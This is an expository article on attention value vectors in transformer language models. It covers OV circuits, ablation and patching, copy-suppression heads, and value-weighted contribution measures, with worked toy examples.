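# Attention value vectors and the interpretation of late layers in transformer language models

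## How a value vector is made, mixed and written back

A transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, computes attention value vectors for every piece of its input text. These lists of numbers hold the content that a large model's thousands of attention heads pass from one position in the text to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's outputs from its internal numbers, often look at the last third or so of the network, where the model's answer becomes visible. If a late head attends strongly to the word "Paris" and the model then answers "Paris", the value vector at "Paris" sometimes held the answer, but not always. Much of the difficulty in interpreting late value vectors is that papers use the same name for quantities at different points in the computation, so this section starts with the arithmetic.

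A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Qwen-3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 of these layers and a $d$ of 4,096. Both parts of a layer take in the running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and add their result to it. The attention layer moves information between positions, while the feed-forward layer works on each position separately.

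The model normalises the vector before each of these steps. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, so doubling the residual stream does not change the output of the normalisation. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) converts them to probabilities for the next token.

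### One head, step by step

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described a head's output in three steps that most later work has kept. The head makes the value vectors, mixes them, and writes the mixture back. Vectors here are rows, as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024). Elhage and colleagues use columns, which reverses the order of every matrix product.

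Let $x_j$ be the normalised residual stream at position $j$, a row of $d$ numbers. A head of width $d_h$ has a value projection $W_V$ of shape $d \times d_h$, and the value vector is

$$v_j = x_j W_V .$$

The head also has query and key projections of the same shape, giving $q_i = x_i W_Q$ at the position that reads and $k_j = x_j W_K$ at each position it might read from. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

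$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i k_j^\top / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i k_m^\top / \sqrt{d_h})} .$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, since these models cannot attend to later text, and the weights at each reading position add up to 1. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating queries and keys. Values are not rotated, so a value vector reflects its position only to the extent that earlier layers have written that information into the residual stream.

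The head then mixes the value vectors into the head activation,

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j ,$$

and its output projection $W_O$, of shape $d_h \times d$, maps the mixture back to the width of the residual stream. The head adds $z_i W_O$ to position $i$. A large weight on a very short value vector therefore adds little, which is the usual situation at attention sinks, positions that receive much attention while carrying little content.

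Software does not run the heads one by one. It lays the activations of all $H$ heads side by side and multiplies the long row by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same computation as cutting the large matrix into one block per head and summing:

$$[\,z_i^{1}, \dots, z_i^{H}\,]\, W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_i^{h} W_O^{h} .$$

This identity is what allows anyone to speak of the contribution of a single head.

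### Two tokens by hand

This example uses a tiny model with $d = 2$, two heads of width 1 and a text of two tokens, and it ignores normalisation. The residual stream is $(2, 1)$ at the first position and $(0, 1)$ at the second, where the model makes its prediction.

Head 1 has $W_V = (1, 0)^\top$, so its value vector is the first coordinate, which is 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. With $W_Q = (0, 1)^\top$ and $W_K = (0.55, 0)^\top$, the query at position 2 is 1 and the two keys are 1.1 and 0. Exponentiating the scores gives about 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The head activation is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 = 1.5$. With an output block of $(1, 2)$, head 1 writes $(1.5, 3)$.

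Head 2 has $W_V = (0, 1)^\top$, which gives a value of 1 at both positions. Its activation is 1 whatever its attention pattern, because any weighted average of 1 and 1 is 1. Its output block is $(2, -1)$, so it writes $1 \cdot (2, -1) = (2, -1)$.

The attention layer adds $(1.5, 3) + (2, -1) = (3.5, 2)$, and the residual stream at position 2 becomes $(3.5, 3)$. If the vocabulary has just two words, P and Q, and the unembedding takes the first coordinate as the logit of P and the second as the logit of Q, then P's logit is higher by 0.5. Head 1 alone adds 1.5 to P's logit and 3 to Q's, so its contribution favours Q even though P ends with the higher logit.

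### Merging the value and output projections

Once the attention weights are fixed, everything between $x_j$ and the head's output is linear, so the two projections combine into one $d \times d$ matrix, the OV matrix:

$$z_i W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O .$$

The query and key projections likewise combine into a QK matrix, $W_Q W_K^\top$, which determines where the head attends. To justify treating the QK and OV matrices separately, Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record the attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In their attention-only models, with normalisation left out, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) uses the same split in experiments, replacing the attention weights and the value vectors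 independently to find out which of them carries a given influence from the prompt.

The OV matrix is large but of low rank. In Qwen-3 8B it has 4,096 rows and columns, yet it passes through a bottleneck of 128 numbers, so its rank is at most 128. In the toy model, head 1 has the OV matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

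and the row of zeros means that nothing in the second coordinate of a source position can get through. Two consequences follow for anyone reading value vectors. The value projection discards most directions of the residual stream (at least 3,968 of 4,096 in Qwen-3 8B), so the absence of some information from one head's value vector does not show that it is absent from the position. The head can also write only into a subspace of 128 dimensions. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a sense of how this looks in practice: for one head in layer 14, 81% of the length of the direction under study lay inside the space that the head could write to.

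A raw value vector also has no fixed scale. Multiplying every entry of $W_V$ by 10 and dividing every entry of $W_O$ by 10 makes the value vectors ten times as long but doesn't change what the model computes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) treats this as one of several rescalings that preserve a transformer's function. Inserting any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix after $W_V$ and its inverse before $W_O$ also preserves the function, so the individual coordinates of a value vector have no meaning by themselves. Only the projected value, $v_j W_O$, is in the coordinates that the rest of the model shares.

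### Five sites that papers conflate

Five places in this computation go by overlapping names. The widths below are those of Qwen-3 8B.

| Site | Formula | Width | Belongs to | Positions it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual input | $x_j$ | 4,096 | source position | $j$, plus whatever earlier layers moved into $j$ |
| Value vector | $v_j = x_j W_V$ | 128 | source position | the same as the residual input |
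| Head activation | $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ | 128 | reading position | all positions up to $i$, weighted by this head |
| Head output | $z_i W_O^h$ | 4,096 | reading position | the same as the head activation |
| Attention-layer output | $\sum_h z_i^h W_O^h$ | 4,096 | reading position | all positions up to $i$, weighted by every head |

The most important difference is between the second and third rows. A value vector belongs to its source position and is the same for every position that attends to it, while a head activation belongs to the attending position and may mix value vectors from hundreds of sources into 128 numbers. Finding the answer in $z$ at the last token therefore shows that the head brought it there, but not where it came from.

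However, a value vector can contain information about more than its own token. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) distinguishes the input to the first layer, which carries no context, from the input to every later layer, which has accumulated information from other tokens through the attention layers below. By layer 30, the value vector at "Paris" may hold a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence.

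Sources name these quantities inconsistently. Elhage and colleagues use "result vector" for the head activation $z$, before the output projection. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the annotated source code of a widely used interpretability library, "result" is the head output, after the projection. According to the same code comments, keeping track of dimensions is the biggest source of bugs. Another page of the documentation, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, lists a single access point both as the attention output and as the residual stream after attention, which differ by the entire incoming residual stream.

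Some interventions on a head's output have the same effect before or after the output projection. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines a head's output as $z$ and notes that zeroing $z$ or zeroing $z W_O^h$ removes the same term from the sum. Similarly, replacing all of $z$ with another vector is equivalent to replacing $z W_O^h$ with that vector's projection. The output's length can differ between the two sites, because $z$ can be scaled up and $W_O^h$ scaled down by the same factor without changing their product. However, the paper measured the size of head outputs both ways in three models and got comparable results.

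Treating a slice of the attention layer's output as the output of one head can reverse the conclusion about what that head does. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for switching off single heads. The code cut the attention layer's output into head-sized slices and set one slice to zero. By that point the output projection has already mixed all the heads together, so no slice corresponds to a single head. In the toy model, removing head 1 properly leaves a residual stream of $(2, 0)$, and the preference for P grows from 0.5 to 2. Zeroing the first coordinate of the layer's output instead leaves $(0, 3)$, which favors Q by 3. This makes head 1 appear to be the main support for P, when it actually works against it.

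Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Each head was scored by the drop in the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated across heads ($r = 0.057$), and their top five heads did not overlap. The results were similar in the smaller DistilGPT2 ($r = 0.001$, again with no overlap). Both models are small and from one family, and it is an open question how severe the scrambling is in other models, but the same algebra applies wherever an output projection mixes heads.

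### Values that several heads share

The table does not show that some models share a value projection between heads. In the original transformer, every head has its own. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention, which divides the $H$ query heads into $G$ groups and gives each group one key projection and one value projection. Setting $G = H$ gives ordinary multi-head attention, and setting $G = 1$ gives the older multi-query attention, in which all heads use the same keys and values. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls the grouped design "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models.

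Grouping is meant to save memory. A model that generates text one token at a time stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step, and loads them to produce each new token. With ordinary attention the cache holds $2 H d_h$ numbers per token in each layer, and grouping reduces this to $2 G d_h$. Ainslie and colleagues tested grouping on T5 XXL, a Google model. Eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average quality score fell only from 47.2 to 47.1.

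Qwen-3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to *Financial Text Classification Based On rLoRA Finetuning On Qwen3-8B model* (2025), so four query heads use each value vector. Laid side by side, the value vectors of one position come to $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ numbers, against 4,096 for the residual stream, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Embeddings*. The head activations still come to $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$, because each query head forms its own mixture. (The match with $d$ is a coincidence of design. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) warns against assuming that $d_h$ equals $d/H$.)

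In such a model, four heads share each value vector. Each head has its own attention weights and its own block of the output projection, so a single value vector has four different projected values, and an edit to it affects all four heads. A claim that "the value vector of head 17" encodes something therefore needs rephrasing for most open models released since 2023.

Values belong to the source position in the sense that a later token has no access to an earlier token's residual stream, only to the keys and values cached from the earlier position at each layer. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave open-weight models short statements about, for example, who is whose daughter, and altered a sparse set of the cached key-value pairs. The models then answered questions as though the prompt had stated different relationships. Some architectures cache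 a compressed code in place of full keys and values, as in DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) describes.

### Ablation, patching, direct and total effect

Most evidence about value vectors comes from changing something inside the model and observing the output. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the last option because an all-zero activation has no special meaning and can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

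Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, an experimenter saves the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation pasted over the original. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the pasted activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. It need not carry information about the sentence being in English or stating a location, since the two prompts agree on those. Pasting from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, and the reverse tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation.

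The patch location determines what the experiment can show. Patching $v_j$ changes what every position attending to $j$ reads from it, through every head that shares the vector, whereas patching $z_i$ changes one head's output at position $i$ without changing what other heads or positions read from $j$.

The size of an effect comes in two versions, and Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, define them with a small causal diagram. The total effect of a component is the change in the output when the experimenter alters the component and lets every later layer respond. The direct effect is the change that travels straight from the component to the output, with all later components held as they were. For logits the direct effect needs no second run. The final residual stream is a sum of everything that the components wrote, so a component that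 wrote $f$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, f\, W_U ,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding (with the learned gain folded in) and RMS is the size of the final residual stream, frozen at the value it had in the original run.

A head can have a direct effect but no total effect. If we add a later component to the toy model that reads the second coordinate and writes back minus half of it, the final stream becomes $(3.5, 1.5)$, and P leads by 2. Without head 1, the stream after attention is $(2, 0)$, so the new component writes zero and P still leads by 2. Head 1 therefore has a direct effect of 1.5 points in favour of Q but no total effect on the lead.

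Lieberum and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of components in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on multiple-choice questions. Among the 45 components with the largest direct effects, the two measures were only loosely correlated. The top two had much smaller total effects than direct effects, and the researchers could not determine why. One head in layer 24 had a larger total effect than direct effect. Most of its total effect came from information it supplied to later heads, which then picked out the answer letter.

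### The other "value vectors"

Some papers use the term "value vector" for something in the feed-forward layer. That layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function to get a set of neuron activations $n_u$, and multiplies these by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Its output is therefore

$$\sum_u n_u\, w_u ,$$

where $w_u$ is the row of $W_{\text{out}}$ that belongs to neuron $u$. An influential reading from 2021 treats the layer as a memory, with the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ as the stored values, and Ferrando and colleagues pass that vocabulary on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call $w_u$ a "value weight", which is safer.

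A feed-forward value vector is part of the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. It has the full width $d$ and already lies in residual-stream coordinates, so the unembedding can translate it directly into a list of vocabulary tokens that is fixed for each neuron. An attention value vector, by contrast, exists only while the model processes a particular text. It has width $d_h$ and needs an output projection before the unembedding can translate it.

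## What the value and output weights of a head copy or suppress

Ablation and patching need a prompt, so their results describe a head on the text that the experimenter chose. A head's OV matrix is the same for every prompt. Multiplying the content of a source position by this matrix gives what the head writes when it attends there. To study the matrix without a prompt, Elhage and colleagues made the drastic simplifying assumption that a source position holds only the embedding of its own token.

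### The token-to-token table

Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If a head attends to token $s$, it writes row $s$ of $W_E$ times $W_{OV}$, scaled by the attention weight. The unembedding $W_U$ turns that into logits. Doing this for the whole vocabulary at once gives a square table,

$$T = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U ,$$

in which the entry at row $s$ and column $t$ is the amount that the head adds to the logit of $t$ for each unit of attention to $s$. (The formula leaves out normalisation.) With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, but all of them pass through the head's narrow value space. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019, that space has 64 dimensions, so the rank of the table is at most 64.

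The tiny two-head model from the worked example can illustrate this if its embedding turns the word P into $(2, 1)$ and Q into $(0, 1)$. Its unembedding is the identity matrix, because each coordinate is already the logit of one word. The tables for the two heads are then

$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When head 1 attends to P, it adds 2 to P's logit and 4 to Q's. When it attends to Q, it adds nothing to either. Head 2 has two identical rows, so it favours P whether it attends to P or Q.

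The diagonal of the table holds each token's effect on its own logit. A head with a strongly positive diagonal copies, since attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. A strongly negative diagonal means that attending to a token makes it less likely. But the sign of an entry alone doesn't show whether the token becomes more likely, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Head 1 has a positive diagonal entry for P, yet attending to P raises Q's logit more. It is safer to check where the diagonal entry ranks within its row.

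Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the table to summarize each head with a single number. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted set of tokens, such as all the plural words, that raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so the two tests are related and share a weakness. The eigenvalues of $T_1$ are 2 and 0, which looks like copying. The researchers warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that the head attends to.

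A table's off-diagonal entries can hold other relations. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a head that maps a concrete noun to its category, so attending to "apple" promotes "fruit". In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that carried a mixture of gender, number and tense information from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

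The table does not take into account the token at the reading position, and this causes a characteristic error in one-layer models. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending back to "keep". Its row for "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights.

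### Why the first feed-forward layer counts as part of the embedding

In GPT-2 small, the raw embedding is a poor approximation of what later heads read. The model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector that marks the current token as "Adobe" also raises the logit for "Adobe" as the next token, which is seldom the right prediction. The first feed-forward layer seems to solve this by writing a second representation of the token.

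McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested this by subtracting the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first feed-forward layer. If later layers needed the original, the model should have become worse. Over 3,000 documents its average loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore replaced $W_E$ with an "effective embedding", the output of the first feed-forward layer when its input is a single token's embedding and attention contributes nothing. This still depends only on the token, so the table keeps its meaning:

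$$T = \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\, W_{OV}\, W_U .$$

### L10H7, a head that suppresses copies

McDougall and colleagues applied this table to head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 10 is the second-to-last. Earlier studies had found that L10H7 and a few other heads systematically lowered the score of the right answer on narrow tasks, which made little sense for a trained model.

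The table's diagonal is strongly negative. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own entry is among the 10 most negative of the roughly 50,000 in its row, and for 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%. (The paper uses column vectors, so each source token has a column there instead of a row.) The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "that". One explanation the researchers considered is that seeing "the" does not make another "the" more likely, so there is no naive copying to suppress.

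This result covers only the idealised case in which a position holds one token and the head attends to nothing else. To check it on real text, the researchers collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, where L10H7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention. They then computed the direct effect of what the head moved from that source. In 78.24% of cases, the source token was among the 10 tokens that the head pushed down most, close to the 84.70% from the weights. When it was in the top 10 but not first, the first was nearly always a closely related word, such as "prison" for "prisons". The head therefore suppresses a small group of related word forms, and the diagonal captures only part of this effect.

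Where L10H7 attends helps explain its purpose. McDougall and colleagues built a similar table for the QK matrix, with the unembedding vector of a predicted token on the query side. For 95.72% of tokens, the head's strongest match was an earlier occurrence of the token the model was about to predict. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Removing the head's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head also compensates when earlier copying heads are removed, because it then has less to suppress.

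The researchers also estimated how much of the head's behavior this account explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the logit of an attended token, and only for the 5% of source tokens the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced everything else with averages. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities.

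That figure is less impressive in context. Similar filtering preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scored higher than L10H7. The explained share fell to 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss instead.

This 2023 result covers one head in a small model. McDougall and colleagues found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in either case. Their method of comparing a weight table with the head's direct effect on real text applies to any late head. The comparison matters because the table alone is computed from an input that never occurs in practice.

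### Chaining heads through their values

A source position in a real model also holds what earlier heads have written there. When a later head's value projection reads an earlier head's output, the later head passes on content that came from a third position. Elhage and colleagues call this value composition.

The arithmetic follows from the definition of a head. Suppose head 1 moves content from position $j$ to position $k$, and head 2, in a later layer, moves it from $k$ to $i$. If we write $a^{(1)}_{kj}$ and $a^{(2)}_{ik}$ for their attention weights, the amount that reaches $i$ by this route is

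$$\sum_k a^{(2)}_{ik}\, a^{(1)}_{kj}\; x_j\, W_{OV}^{(1)} W_{OV}^{(2)} .$$

When a head moves the output of an earlier head, the result has the same form as the output of one head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a "virtual" attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

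A virtual head can do something quite different from its parts. If head 2 of the tiny model sat in a layer after head 1, the OV matrix of the pair would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from the embedding of P, this route adds 8 to P's logit and subtracts 4 from Q's. Head 1 on its own favours Q when it attends to P. The two tables, read separately, don't show this route, which is the strongest copying path in the model.

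The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Qwen-3 8B has 36 layers of 32 heads and therefore 645,120 pairs of heads in different layers, before counting chains of three. Elhage and colleagues screened pairs with a score that compares the size of the product with the sizes of its factors,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} W_{OV}^{(2)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(2)} \rVert_F} ,$$

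where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. From this they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, no pair scored much above chance.

Many weak pairs could still matter together, so Elhage and colleagues also measured the total contribution of virtual heads. They froze the attention patterns, as in their thought experiment, and ran the model several times. On each run, every head added its output from the previous run to the residual stream instead of its new output, and on the first run it added zero. The first run therefore contains only the direct path from embedding to logits, the second adds paths through one head, and the third adds paths through two. The drop in loss at the last step was small, so virtual heads contributed little. Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger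 models, which have far more of them, but this can't be determined from a two-layer model without feed-forward layers.

### Splitting the weights without regard to heads

All of these tables treat the head as the unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead learned the units through training. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a small remainder. In a value matrix, each subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction, which can span the value spaces of all the heads in the layer.

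A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the training procedure has to select a useful one. An auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is for every token of a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure then shrinks the less important subcomponents by varying amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these amounts are random, and an adversarial search picks others to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low. Subcomponents rated unimportant must therefore be removable in almost any combination with one another.

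The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, a 768-dimensional residual stream and six 128-dimensional heads per layer. The 24 weight matrices (all except the embedding) yielded about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which about 205 mattered at a typical position. In the second layer, 226 belonged to the value matrix and 97 to the output matrix, and most of these had weight in several heads. One value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another responds mostly to words that locate things in time.

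The decomposition is an approximation. Randomly shrinking the unimportant pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. A long enough adversarial search broke the decomposition completely.

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked at previous-token heads in the second layer. One head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most of the others also favour recent tokens. A single query subcomponent causes much of this preference. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had strongly favoured them. Heads that attend to the same place for the same reason might also copy the same content.

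To find out, the researchers compared the directions that the heads' OV matrices read and write. In row notation, they computed for each head

$$M_{\text{read}} = W_{OV} W_{OV}^\top, \qquad M_{\text{write}} = W_{OV}^\top W_{OV} ,$$

and measured the overlap between heads $a$ and $b$ as

$$S(M_a, M_b) = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle_F}{\lVert M_a \rVert_F\, \lVert M_b \rVert_F} ,$$

where the numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. $S$ is 1 for two heads that use the same directions in the same proportions and 0 for heads that share none. The two heads of the tiny model score 0 on both reading and writing. The researchers also weighted the input directions by how much the model's activations vary along them, so that unused directions would not count.

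Random matrices do not score 0. For heads of this size the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{d_h}{d + d_h + 1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.143 ,$$

and a simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same figure. For the weighted version, which has no simple formula, the researchers simulated a separate baseline.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the previous-token heads as using "non-overlapping subspaces", but their results are weaker than that. The overlap in what the heads read was at or slightly below chance, the overlap in what they write was at or slightly above it, and the paper calls these effects very weak. Six heads of width 128 could divide 768 dimensions among themselves with no overlap, but these heads do overlap. The results still count against the heads being near-duplicates, so the OV table of one previous-token head probably covers only part of what the layer carries forward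 from the previous token.

### What the tables leave out

Normalisation is the least serious omission. It mostly rescales a vector by a positive factor, which does not change the order of the entries within a row, so rankings like those for L10H7 largely hold. Comparisons between rows or between heads are less reliable, because the factor depends on everything else in the residual stream at that position.

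In later layers, the output side of a table built from single tokens becomes more reliable and the input side less so. A late head is close to the unembedding, so it often acts mostly through its direct effect on the logits, as McDougall and colleagues found when they traced the paths by which L10H7 affects the loss. But by then the source position holds much more than information about its own token. They measured this on the key side of L10H7 by keeping only the part of the input that lay along the effective embedding of the attended token. The head's attention to its most important tokens, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. When they let the earlier layers process the token without information from other words, the drop shrank to 0.06. The values come from the same residual stream, so a table built from single tokens cannot show what the head does with information from other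 words.

Large entries can also be accidental, because a table with billions of entries and a rank of 64 cannot set each entry independently, and creating useful entries also creates unwanted ones. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured this in a one-layer model by estimating how the loss changes when a single token-to-token weight is removed. On the direct path from embedding to logits, the largest weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so sorting by size did not reliably find the weights that mattered. It sometimes worked well, though. For example, the largest weights of a unit that responded to Chinese text were among its most useful.

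A row of the table takes effect only if the head attends to that token. Xiao and colleagues reported heads whose OV matrices encoded a useful relation, such as "apple" to "fruit", but which often failed to attend to the right word. The QK matrix determines attention, so it needs its own analysis. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) split this matrix into pairs of directions, one for the reading position and one for the source, and ranked the pairs by strength. In a toy model where they knew which concepts should trigger attention, the strongest pairs lined up with those concepts. The researchers also found indirect evidence for the same pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. The weights supply the candidate directions, but finding out which are present at a given position requires running the model on a text.

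## How much each value vector adds to a head's output

Each attention head computes a row of weights for every position in a text. Plots of these weights are probably the most common way to show what a head does, but they leave out the value vectors. The head's output is the weighted sum of those vectors, so a source position with a weight of 0.9 may add almost nothing if its value vector is small, or may contribute a vector that points against the direction of the sum.

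Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts that Jain and Wallace changed the weights in text classifiers and found that the predictions often barely moved, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not fully rule out an explanatory role. Part of this question can be answered without an experiment, because the weights and value vectors together determine how much of a head's output comes from each position.

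### From attention weights to contribution weights

Let $\tilde v_j = v_j W_O$ be the projected value at position $j$, so that the head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j .$$

The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is only one factor in each term. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole term, $a_{ij} \lVert \tilde v_j \rVert$. This measure is called norm-weighted attention, and later papers also call it value-weighted attention.

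They applied it to BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put a great deal of attention on the separator, a marker at the end of each paragraph, but the separator contributed little once the lengths were included. Its attention weight tended to be higher where its projected value was shorter (rank correlation −0.69), whereas for ordinary tokens the two were almost unrelated (−0.06). BERT also discounted common words through their values. Rarer words tended to have longer projected values (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but frequency rank was almost unrelated to the attention a word received (0.06).

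Length says nothing about direction, and two long vectors can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore projected each term onto the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij} \tilde v_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j) .$$

The three factors on the right are the attention weight, the length of the projected value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The contributions to one output add up to 1 because the terms add up to $o_i$. A single contribution can exceed 1, or be negative if the projected value points against the output.

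Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their projected values lie on a single axis at −0.2 and 4. The output is $0.9 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.22$.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Projected value | −0.2 | 4 |
| Weighted value | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Contribution weight | −0.82 | 1.82 |

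In an attention plot, the head would appear to read position 1. Norm-weighted attention ranks position 2 first, but position 1 still looks like a smaller source of the same output. The contribution weights show that position 1's contribution is negative and cancels 45% of position 2's.

Contribution weights need care when the output is close to zero. If the attention on position 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the output falls to 0.01 and the contributions become −19 and 20, although the two terms have hardly grown. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that uses the output of the whole attention layer instead of the head's. The contributions then sum to 1 across all heads and positions, and a head that writes almost nothing usually gets small ones.

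A term's contribution also doesn't predict how removing the term would change the output. For example, the weighted values $(1, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ add up to $(1, 0)$. The second is at right angles to the sum, so its contribution is exactly 0, but removing it would change the output to $(1, 1)$.

### Testing the measures by removing tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In every head, they scored each token by its average weight over the later positions that could attend to it. For contribution weights, they ranked tokens by absolute value, so a strongly opposing token counted as important. They then set the projected values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, so that each change carried through to the layers above. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gives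 the actual next token less probability. If a measure is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring tokens should raise it little.

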